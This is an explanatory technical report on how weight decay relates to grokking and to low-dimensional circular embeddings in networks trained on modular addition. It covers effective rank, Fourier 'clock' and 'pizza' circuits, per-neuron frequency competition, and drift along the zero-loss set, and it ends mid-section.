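# Weight Decay and Low-Dimensional Geometric Structure in Learned Embeddings

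## The modular addition experiment and what is measured in it

Weight decay shrinks every weight, or adjustable number, in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. Engineers use it mainly to stop networks from fitting noise in their training data. Small networks trained with weight decay to do arithmetic can first memorise their training examples while failing on all others, often for thousands of further steps, before they begin to answer unseen examples correctly. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Over the same period, the weights often shrink, and the vectors that represent the input numbers come to lie on circles in a few dimensions.

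How these changes are related is an open question. Researchers have studied it mostly through one small experiment, addition modulo a prime number, because they can list every possible input and read a trained network's solution from its weights.

### The task

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The experiment uses a prime p in place of twelve. The network receives two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p−1, and must output (a+b) mod p, the remainder when a+b is divided by p. With p = 97 there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random selection of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The network therefore has to fill in the blanks of a partly empty table, which *Grokking* (Power, Burda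 and colleagues, 2022) compares to solving a Sudoku.

Nothing in the input marks the symbols as numbers. Each one enters as a string of p digits, all zero except for a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. Multiplying this string by the embedding matrix picks out one row of the matrix, and that row is the symbol's embedding, typically a vector of 128 numbers. The rows start out random, so at first the vector for 5 lies no nearer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 60. Any order that appears among them later comes from training. The middle layers combine the embeddings of a and b into one internal vector. The last weight matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into p scores, one per possible answer, and the highest score counts as the network's answer. (Some of the simpler networks have no separate embedding matrix; their first layer of weights does the same work.)

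Much of the later work copies the set-up of Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took p = 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, using all the training pairs at every step. Their network was a one-layer transformer, in which an attention step carries information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign, where the answer appears. It fitted the training pairs early on, and its accuracy on the unseen pairs came close to 100% after about 10,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, ran nearly the same experiment with p = 97 and 2,822 training pairs, from 30 random starting points. Every network memorised its training pairs within 250 steps, and 29 of the 30 later generalised. The onset of generalisation, defined as the first step with 95% accuracy on unseen pairs, fell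 between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

Other groups set the threshold at 90% or 99%, and test accuracy before the onset can be higher than the word "memorisation" suggests. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a multilayer perceptron, a stack of weight matrices with a non-linear function between them, on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. It fitted the training pairs by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the remaining pairs at step 33,000. Between those steps, its test accuracy was about 20%. Blind guessing would give about 1%, though they describe the 20% as near chance.

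### Loss, accuracy and the two forms of weight decay

Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the highest score falls on the right answer. Training cannot work on accuracy directly, since a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it where it was. It works on the loss, a smooth measure of error. For a pair with right answer y and scores $z_0, \dots, z_{p-1}$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy

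$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. It approaches 1 as the right answer's score rises further above the others, but never gets there, so the loss never reaches zero. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by widening the margin between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. This is one reason the weights keep changing long after training accuracy has stopped improving.

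Each step of plain gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill. The learning rate α sets how far. Weight decay can enter this procedure as a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which the experimenter adds to the loss L:

$$L(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where θ stands for all the weights together. It can also leave the loss alone and shrink the weights directly as part of the step:

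$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta).$$

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) traces the direct rule to Hanson and Pratt (1988). Under plain gradient descent, the direct rule and the penalty are equivalent. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, so a step on the penalised loss gives θ − α∇L − αλ′θ, which is the direct rule with λ = αλ′.

The equivalence fails for Adam, the optimiser used in most of these experiments. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of how large that gradient usually is. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with usually large gradients decay less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, rescales only the gradient of the unpenalised loss and shrinks every weight by the same fraction. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight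 Decay* (2025), adding momentum to gradient descent is enough to break the equivalence.

Nanda and colleagues, like Mehendale and Chopra, train their transformers using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so decay alone multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Without other updates, a weight would shrink to 2% of its starting value after 4,000 steps, well before a typical onset.

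The form of the decay also affects the trained network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31 with Adam and the penalty form. Judging by each neuron's outgoing weights, the solution used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they rescaled each neuron's decay to match the size of its gradient, without changing the gradients, the count rose to about 254. Their checks found that both kinds of network added by the same method. The number of neurons used therefore depends on how the decay enters the update as well as on what the task requires.

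### The first observation

The experiment goes back to Power and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained two-layer transformers on the tables of a dozen operations. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

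They produced this curve without any weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can start. So the original demonstration of grokking does not depend on an explicit pull towards small weights. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their set-up when they trained without regularisation, the general name for weight decay and other restraints on fitting.

Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other training methods on a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, giving each method 100,000 steps. The alternatives included dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), noise in the gradients or the weights, and larger and smaller learning rates. Weight decay did best, and with it the network needed less than half as much training data as with most of the alternatives. The researchers also tested a version of weight decay that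 pulled the weights back towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. This helped too, but less, and they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

Later experiments with tighter controls support the importance of weight decay, within limits. Manir and Rupa found that it had the most influence on whether their networks generalised, and that only a narrow range of strengths worked, with failure both below and above it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes for addition modulo 23 over 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using the penalty form of decay and plain gradient descent. Some networks generalised, some memorised the training pairs without going on to generalise, and others fitted the training pairs but later stopped fitting them. In an example of this last outcome, the decay was about ten times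 that of the example that generalised, though the learning rates also differed.

Power and colleagues also made the first plots of the geometry. They reduced the output-layer vectors of a network trained on addition to two dimensions, and the symbols formed a ring on which neighbours differed by 8. The pattern was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### Size, dimension and layout

A ring in a picture combines three properties that can be measured separately: how large the weights are, how many dimensions they use, and how regularly the symbols are arranged.

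The simplest measure is the weight norm, which gives the size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, taken over one matrix or the whole network. Here, "shrinking" means a decrease in this norm.

The p embeddings are points in a 128-dimensional space, and the singular values of the embedding matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far these points extend along each of their main axes. If all the points lie in one plane through the origin, only two singular values differ from zero. In trained matrices, the points extend at least slightly in every direction, so measuring dimension by counting the non-zero values would nearly always give the maximum.

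In 2007, *The Effective Rank* by Roy and Vetterli proposed a softer count of a matrix's directions, for use in signal processing. The method divides each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares $q_i$, computes the entropy $H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$ with natural logarithms, and defines the effective rank as $e^H$. Four equal singular values of 8.5 have shares of ¼ each, so the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is exactly 4. The values 17, 1, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The large share contributes 0.138 to the entropy and the three small ones together contribute 0.449, which gives an entropy of 0.587. The effective rank is therefore $e^{0.587}$, or about 1.80, although the matrix has four directions.

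The weight norm of a matrix is also the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which makes it easy to set the two quantities side by side:

| Singular values | Weight norm | Effective rank | Effective rank from squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5, 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 17.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 17.1 | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| 1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.80 | 1.07 |

The top two matrices are almost equally large but differ greatly in dimension. The bottom matrix is the middle one scaled down to a tenth of its size, and it has the same effective rank because shrinking a matrix evenly never lowers its effective rank. The effective rank falls only if some directions shrink more than others. In this report, "compression" means this fall in the number of directions.

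The last column squares the singular values before taking shares, as some grokking papers do, including *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026). Squaring gives more weight to the large values and so produces lower counts. Figures from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

Size and dimension do not always change together in real networks either. Truong trained perceptrons on addition modulo 59 while holding the norm of the whole network fixed. In the runs that generalised fastest, the effective rank of the embedding fell from about 50 at the onset to about 7 at the end of training. The time of measurement matters, because the effective rank at the onset was typically three to five times its final value in these perceptrons. In a perceptron that Mehendale and Chopra trained far past its onset, the norm of the first layer grew from 731 to 1,059 while its effective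 rank fell from 114 to 104, because the strongest directions grew and the weak ones stayed the same.

Layout concerns which symbol sits where. A circular layout of frequency k places symbol a at the angle 2πka/p, so that the circle winds round k times as a runs through the symbols. The ring on which neighbours differ by 8 fits frequency 12 for p = 97, since 12 × 8 = 96 is one short of 97. To find how strongly an embedding matrix with rows $e_a$ uses a given frequency, one computes its Fourier power,

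$$P_k = \Big\|\sum_a e_a \cos\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_a e_a \sin\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}\Big\|^2,$$

and divides by the total over all frequencies, of which there are 48 for p = 97. In random vectors every frequency has a similar share. In the trained transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, about four frequencies held 90% of the power. Nanda and colleagues found six of any consequence in their embedding matrix, five of which the rest of the network used for its Fourier circuit, the set of weights that does the adding.

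Each frequency takes two dimensions, a cosine and a sine, so a layout with four frequencies needs only about eight dimensions. But a low-dimensional layout does not necessarily have few frequencies. If 97 symbols are spaced evenly around a circle in shuffled order, the effective rank is 2, just as for the ordered circle, but the Fourier power is scattered over many frequencies. Regularity can also occur without low dimension. In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons, each hidden unit followed nearly a single wave, but together the units covered most of the 48 frequencies, and the first layer used most of its 128 directions.

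A regular layout does not guarantee generalisation. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising with periodic embeddings.

In transformers that learn modular addition, compression and generalisation usually arrive close together, and researchers disagree about which causes the other. One view is that compression causes generalisation, because memorised answers use large weights and many directions, and weight decay removes them and leaves the general rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a version of this view in *Omnigrok*, based on the size of the weights. Plotted against the weight norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped, so a network whose weights are too large can fit its training examples and still fail on the others. The opposing view is that a network generalises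 when it has learned the right features, here the right waves, and uses few directions afterwards because a few waves need no more. If compression causes generalisation, it should begin before test accuracy rises, and forcing a network into few directions from the start should make it generalise sooner. If compression is a by-product, it should come during the rise or after it, and forcing it early should not speed up generalisation.

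## The Fourier circuits found in trained models

Circles suit modular addition because angles wrap around just as the numbers do. A network that has placed its symbols on circles can add two symbols by adding their angles. Researchers have traced this calculation through the weights of several kinds of network.

### Adding by rotation

Take a single frequency k and write ω for 2πk/p. The embedding matrix sends symbol a to the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) and symbol b to the point (cos ωb, sin ωb). The middle layers then need the point that belongs to a+b, and the school identities for the sum of two angles give it:

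$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

Both lines multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Weight matrices alone cannot multiply two inputs together, so this step needs either attention or the non-linear function in the middle layer. The last step is linear. The unembedding holds the point (cos ωc, sin ωc) for every possible answer c, and the score of c is

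$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c = \cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

This equals 1 when c is (a+b) mod p and is smaller for every other c. The network runs the calculation at several frequencies at once and adds the results, so the full score is

$$z_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where α_k is the strength of frequency k.

A case small enough to do by hand is p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. At frequency 1, symbol 3 sits at (−0.901, 0.434) and symbol 5 at (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. The point (0.623, 0.782) is where symbol 1 sits, one seventh of the way round. The scores at each of the three possible frequencies are:

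| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highest at each frequency alone, but its closest rivals differ. They are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and 4 and 5 at frequency 2. Because a close rival at one frequency scores lower at the others, adding the columns widens the right answer's margin. The margin is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 1.60 with frequencies 1 and 2, and 3.50 with all three.

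### Why one circle is rarely enough

With a larger prime, the margin between the correct answer's score and the closest wrong answer's score is much smaller. At p = 97, one circle of unit size gives a margin of 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.002. Changing the frequency does not help, because 97 is prime and every frequency produces the same 97 values in a different order. The network would still answer every pair correctly, but its loss would be high unless it multiplied the scores by a very large number, which requires large weights.

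Adding a few more circles changes this quickly. The table below uses example frequencies, all at unit strength. Its last column gives the factor by which the network must multiply its scores to make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer.

| Frequencies at p = 97 | Dimensions | Margin | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0021 | 2,200 |
| 1 and 10 | 4 | 0.205 | 22.5 |
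| 1, 5 and 25 | 6 | 0.78 | 5.9 |
| all 48 | 96 | 48.5 | 0.095 |

A network with a single circle would use the fewest dimensions but need the largest weights. A preference for small weights therefore favours at least a few circles here, which shows that it does not always favour fewer dimensions.

The frequencies in the table are well spread, but random ones also work. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m random frequencies give a margin above δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

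$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For p = 97, ρ = ½ and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.7, so four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. The number required grows only logarithmically with p. In networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies also closely followed a logarithmic curve. Single-frequency solutions were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings searched.

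### Tracing the circuit in a transformer

Nanda and colleagues reconstructed this algorithm from the weights of their one-layer transformer, with p = 113. The model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A low score at one frequency can cancel a wrong answer's high score at another. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score is negative at frequency 52.

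They first examined the output. The product of the last two weight matrices maps the 512 neurons of the middle layer to 113 scores. If the network uses five frequencies, this matrix should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. A matrix built from only these patterns differed from the real one by less than 0.55% of the real one's norm. Each pattern goes with one weighted combination of neurons, which should follow a wave in a+b. A single wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each of the ten combinations. The sum of five cosines in the formula for z_c explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

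Further back in the network, 433 of the 512 neurons were close to quadratic expressions in the cosines and sines of one frequency. The products in those expressions come partly from attention. Each of the network's four parallel attention heads combines information from the positions of a and b in some proportion. In two of the heads, this proportion was a wave in a and b, and the head multiplied it by the waves it carried forward. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay kept the embedding matrix small and the network compensated elsewhere. If so, the norm of the embedding matrix alone can be a misleading measure of how strongly the network uses it.

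To test whether the network relied on these patterns, they deleted parts of it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the test loss by 70%, but the absolute change was tiny because the loss was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to begin with and the answers were already correct. The reverse test is more informative. When they removed only the ten directions from the middle layer's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

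Four more runs from other random starting points learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies, three or four in each run. Networks with other primes, other amounts of training data or a second layer also learned it, with two to five frequencies that varied by run. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay are a partial exception. All six that generalised answered at least about 99.6% of unseen pairs correctly, using five to nine frequencies, but their embedding matrices were not concentrated on those frequencies.

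### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they looked for it in earlier versions of the same network using two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in a+b at the five final frequencies in the scores, so a low value means the circuit can already do the task alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only those five frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs, so a high value means the network has come to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised.

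The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, and restricted loss stays high. The network answers its training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The sum of squared weights declines.
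- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly, the sum of squared weights falls sharply, and the embedding matrix concentrates on a few frequencies.

On this reading, test accuracy jumps late because the memorised answers interfere with a circuit that already works until weight decay removes them. The restricted loss supports this timing well, because it detected the circuit while test accuracy was still poor. The evidence for the role of weight decay is weaker. The weights shrink at the same time as the jump, but this would also happen if the growing circuit made the memorised weights unnecessary and removing them changed little. The restricted loss can date the circuit only after training, because calculating it requires the final frequencies. All five runs finished memorising at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

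### The clock and the pizza

Other transformers add without multiplying a's coordinates by b's. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared a normal transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to always take equal amounts from a and b. They called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock. In the network with fixed attention, they found what they considered a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

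The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two symbols:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega a + \sin\omega b) = \cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the sums divide the disc into slices. The midpoint's angle is only half the angle of a+b, or half of it plus a half turn. The middle layer repairs this by taking absolute values, which a ReLU layer can do easily (ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero). The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so differences of absolute values double the angle. The score becomes

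$$\big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

This method's weakness is the extra factor, which lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.62 for a = 3, b = 5 and p = 7 at frequency 1. When two symbols are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the score nearly vanishes.

The two can be told apart because the right answer's score should depend on the gap a−b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score varied among pairs with the same gap, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. This fraction was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the normal one. When they kept one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

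The pizza network also needed more circles than the normal transformer. With three, it answered 91.4% of pairs correctly, while the normal transformer reached 100%. Each of the pizza network's circles had a companion circle, on which symbols from opposite sides of the first were neighbours, and with all six circles it too reached 100%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions formed early in training and that weight decay later reduced their influence on the answers, though they remained visible in the embeddings. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found a sixth frequency in their embedding matrix that later layers hardly used. Counting an embedding's dimensions can therefore overstate how many the network needs.

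Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

Circles were also less universal in these experiments than earlier work had suggested. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones passed the test for circular embeddings. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves. However, the test was strict, requiring each of the embedding's four main axes to follow a single wave almost perfectly. Two circles of nearly the same size can share their axes, which makes the embedding fail the test even though both circles are intact. Some of the looping curves may come from such pairs of circles.

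### One algorithm or two

In 2025, two papers from an overlapping group argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. Both start from the individual neuron. In the first layer after the embeddings, before the non-linear function, nearly every neuron computes

$$\cos(\omega a + \phi) + \cos(\omega b + \chi),$$

where φ and χ are its phases, meaning how far its two waves are shifted. This holds in normal transformers, in those with fixed attention and in perceptrons.

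McCracken and colleagues describe what such neurons do in terms of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron with frequency k still narrows down the answer because it is active only when the answer lies on a certain arc of circle k. Arcs on several different circles have only one answer in common. At this level of description, the clock and the pizza do the same thing, but so would almost any method built on a few circles.

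In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved that the phases determine the shape that all neurons of one frequency form together. If φ = χ in every neuron, the p² input pairs fall on a two-dimensional disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the pairs fall on a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions. Under the theorem's assumptions, this layer cannot produce the arrangement that Zhong and colleagues described for the clock algorithm, in which every pair already lies on a circle at the angle of its sum.

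They then examined trained networks with p = 59, including a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance among neurons of the same frequency, and both showed the disc. The torus appeared in perceptrons that receive the two embeddings concatenated instead of added. The same pattern held in hundreds of other networks.

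This is good evidence against the clock as a description of the first layer, since it includes one of the networks used to define the term. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remain, and the products that Nanda and colleagues found in the attention heads still need explaining. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained on 90% of the table with very light weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that networks given 60% or more of the table generalise at once, so the result probably describes finished solutions better than it describes grokking. The dispute matters little for counting dimensions, because the embedding uses two per frequency either way.

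### Networks that use every frequency

A researcher can also construct a solution from this kind of neuron by hand, without any training. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov gave explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and showed that the network gives the correct answer for every pair. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) explains why the weights work. Each neuron squares the sum of its two waves, and its outgoing weight for answer c is cos(ωc + φ + χ). Multiplying the square by this weight gives several terms. The phases cancel in one of them, cos ω(a+b−c). Every other term keeps a phase, so those terms average to zero over many neurons with random phases. Summing the remaining term over all frequencies gives a single spike at the right answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) extends the argument to ReLU neurons, for which the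 probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the layer gets wider.

Training also produces weights of this form. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar waves in networks that add four numbers modulo 11. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model has to look up the values of variables before adding them, and one neuron's response to all input pairs matches Gromov's formula almost exactly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from the angle-sum identities in a model that outputs the answer as a picture.

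The most detailed account of such a network is by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, usually on the whole table of sums. The network has no separate embedding matrix. After training, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both followed a single wave of the same frequency, and the outgoing wave had twice the phase of the incoming one. This agrees with Gromov's rule, because the network adds its two inputs before anything else, which forces φ = χ and makes φ + χ equal to 2φ. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies for p = 23, with phases spread evenly.

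Equal phases have a cost. Some of the terms that cancel in Gromov's solution now survive, and for neurons that square their input He and colleagues calculated what is left. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$-1 + \tfrac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \tfrac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \tfrac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For a = 3 and b = 5 with p = 23, answer 8 scores 10.5, the false answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The false peaks come from the same factor that weakens the pizza algorithm. They do no harm here, because the right answer stands well above them. Although the formula assumes squaring, it is a fair guide to the ReLU network: when He and colleagues replaced ReLU by squaring in the trained network, it still answered every pair correctly.

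### Competition within each neuron

A neuron's weights start out random and so contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues followed how one frequency comes to dominate. Let α and β be the sizes of a given frequency in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be the difference between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming one. While all the weights are still small, and for neurons that square their input,

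$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

and D moves towards zero. A frequency therefore grows faster the larger it already is and the better its phases match. The frequencies in a neuron do not affect each other at this stage. They grow side by side, and the one with the best start pulls away until the others are negligible. If all start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase difference wins.

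This explains why a wide network keeps every frequency. The frequencies compete separately in each neuron, from a different random start, so with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency should win in about 46 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a nearly even split in networks trained on a more general form of modular addition.

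The contest occurs even when the training set contains the whole table, so it does not depend on earlier memorisation. To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained the network on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2. They also describe three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorises its training pairs and its weights grow quickly. One frequency already leads in each neuron, with a lot of noise from the others. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike and has seen the mirror image of most test pairs. On pairs it has seen in neither order, it fails completely. (The same effect may lie behind the 20% test accuracy that Manir and Rupa recorded before the onset in a perceptron trained on 20% of the table, if it too ignored the order of its inputs.)

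In the second stage, the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss drops sharply. In the third, which begins at about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay is the only strong force left. The weights shrink and test accuracy slowly rises to 100%.

In both accounts, weight decay removes what the general rule does not need, but they differ on the size of the weights. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup, whereas in this network the average norm was still rising during most of the improvement on unseen pairs. Generalisation therefore need not coincide with a fall in the overall weight norm, even under strong weight decay. The number of frequencies in each neuron did fall in the second stage.

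### Regular without being low-dimensional

Each neuron can come to use fewer frequencies without the network as a whole using fewer. In the network of He and colleagues, as in Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons, each neuron ends with one frequency, but the 11 frequencies together take 22 dimensions. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) gives an upper limit of p−1 dimensions, the number spanned by the waves in a+b at all frequencies. A network that uses every frequency at p = 113 would therefore need 112 dimensions, compared with the ten that carry the answer in the transformer.

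Such a network can also look disordered. If all frequencies are equally strong, the symbols' vectors are all equally far from one another and the Fourier spectrum of the whole matrix is flat, as one would expect from random vectors. The order shows up only in individual neurons, so a flat spectrum for the whole matrix does not prove that the layout is irregular.

Many networks fall between these cases. Sager and colleagues trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31. On average, the strongest 6.7 of the 15 frequencies were enough to recover 95% of the test accuracy. When they replaced ordinary gradients with a different learning rule, the average was 9.3 frequencies.

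Using every frequency lowers the loss. In hand-built networks with p = 23 and 128 neurons of fixed size, He and colleagues found that the loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.03 with four and to less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. Transformers nonetheless keep only a handful. McCracken and colleagues investigated why by changing one feature of the network at a time. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no embedding matrix used all the available frequencies, which number about half as many as the symbols. Adding either a trainable embedding matrix or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a few, and they write that they do not know why. They penalised large weights in all of these networks, so weight decay alone does not reduce the number of frequencies, and its effect depends on how the layers are arranged.

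## What weight decay does after the training examples are memorised

The weights of a network that has memorised its training pairs can still change in many ways without spoiling the fit. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, measured this freedom in a perceptron with 6,528 weights, trained on 158 of the 289 pairs of addition modulo 17. Each training pair fixes 17 scores, so an exact fit places 2,686 conditions on the weights. Between memorisation and generalisation, this left 3,842 independent directions in which a small change to the weights had almost no effect on any training score. All the weight settings that fit the training examples exactly form the zero-loss set. The weight norm varies across this set, so weight decay can move the network from one exact fit to another.

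### A model with two weights

Musat (2025) illustrates the movement in *The Geometry of Grokking* with the model $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained only on the example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1).

| Stage | Weights | Squared norm | Answer to 1 + 1 | Answer to 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After fitting | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| After the slide | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

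The squared error is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which has the same slope for both weights. Fitting therefore raises both by about 1 and leaves their difference at 2. Every point on the line $w_1+w_2=2$ fits the example and has the form (1−u, 1+u), with squared norm 2 + 2u². The model reaches this line near u = 1. Weight decay then shrinks u towards zero unopposed, because changing u does not affect the answer to 1 + 1.

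Weight decay also pulls the sum of the two weights below 2, but this raises the training loss. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the two effects balance when each weight is 0.952, slightly off the line. Musat tried three strengths of decay. The training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred. Weaker decay kept the model closer to the line but delayed generalisation.

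The squared norm doubles during fitting and then halves, so comparing the norm before and after training would show no change.

Weight decay improves the answers here only because ordinary addition has the smallest weights of any rule that fits the example. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", the correct weights would have been (0, 2), and weight decay would have moved the model away from them.

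### Why the loss hardly acts along the set

In a real network the zero-loss set is curved, so it is less obvious that the loss has almost no effect on movement along it. Musat's example is the loss $(y-x^2)^2$, which is zero on a parabola. On the inside of the curve, the gradient is 2.2° from perpendicular to the curve at a distance of 0.1 from the point (1, 1), and 0.2° from perpendicular at a distance of 0.01.

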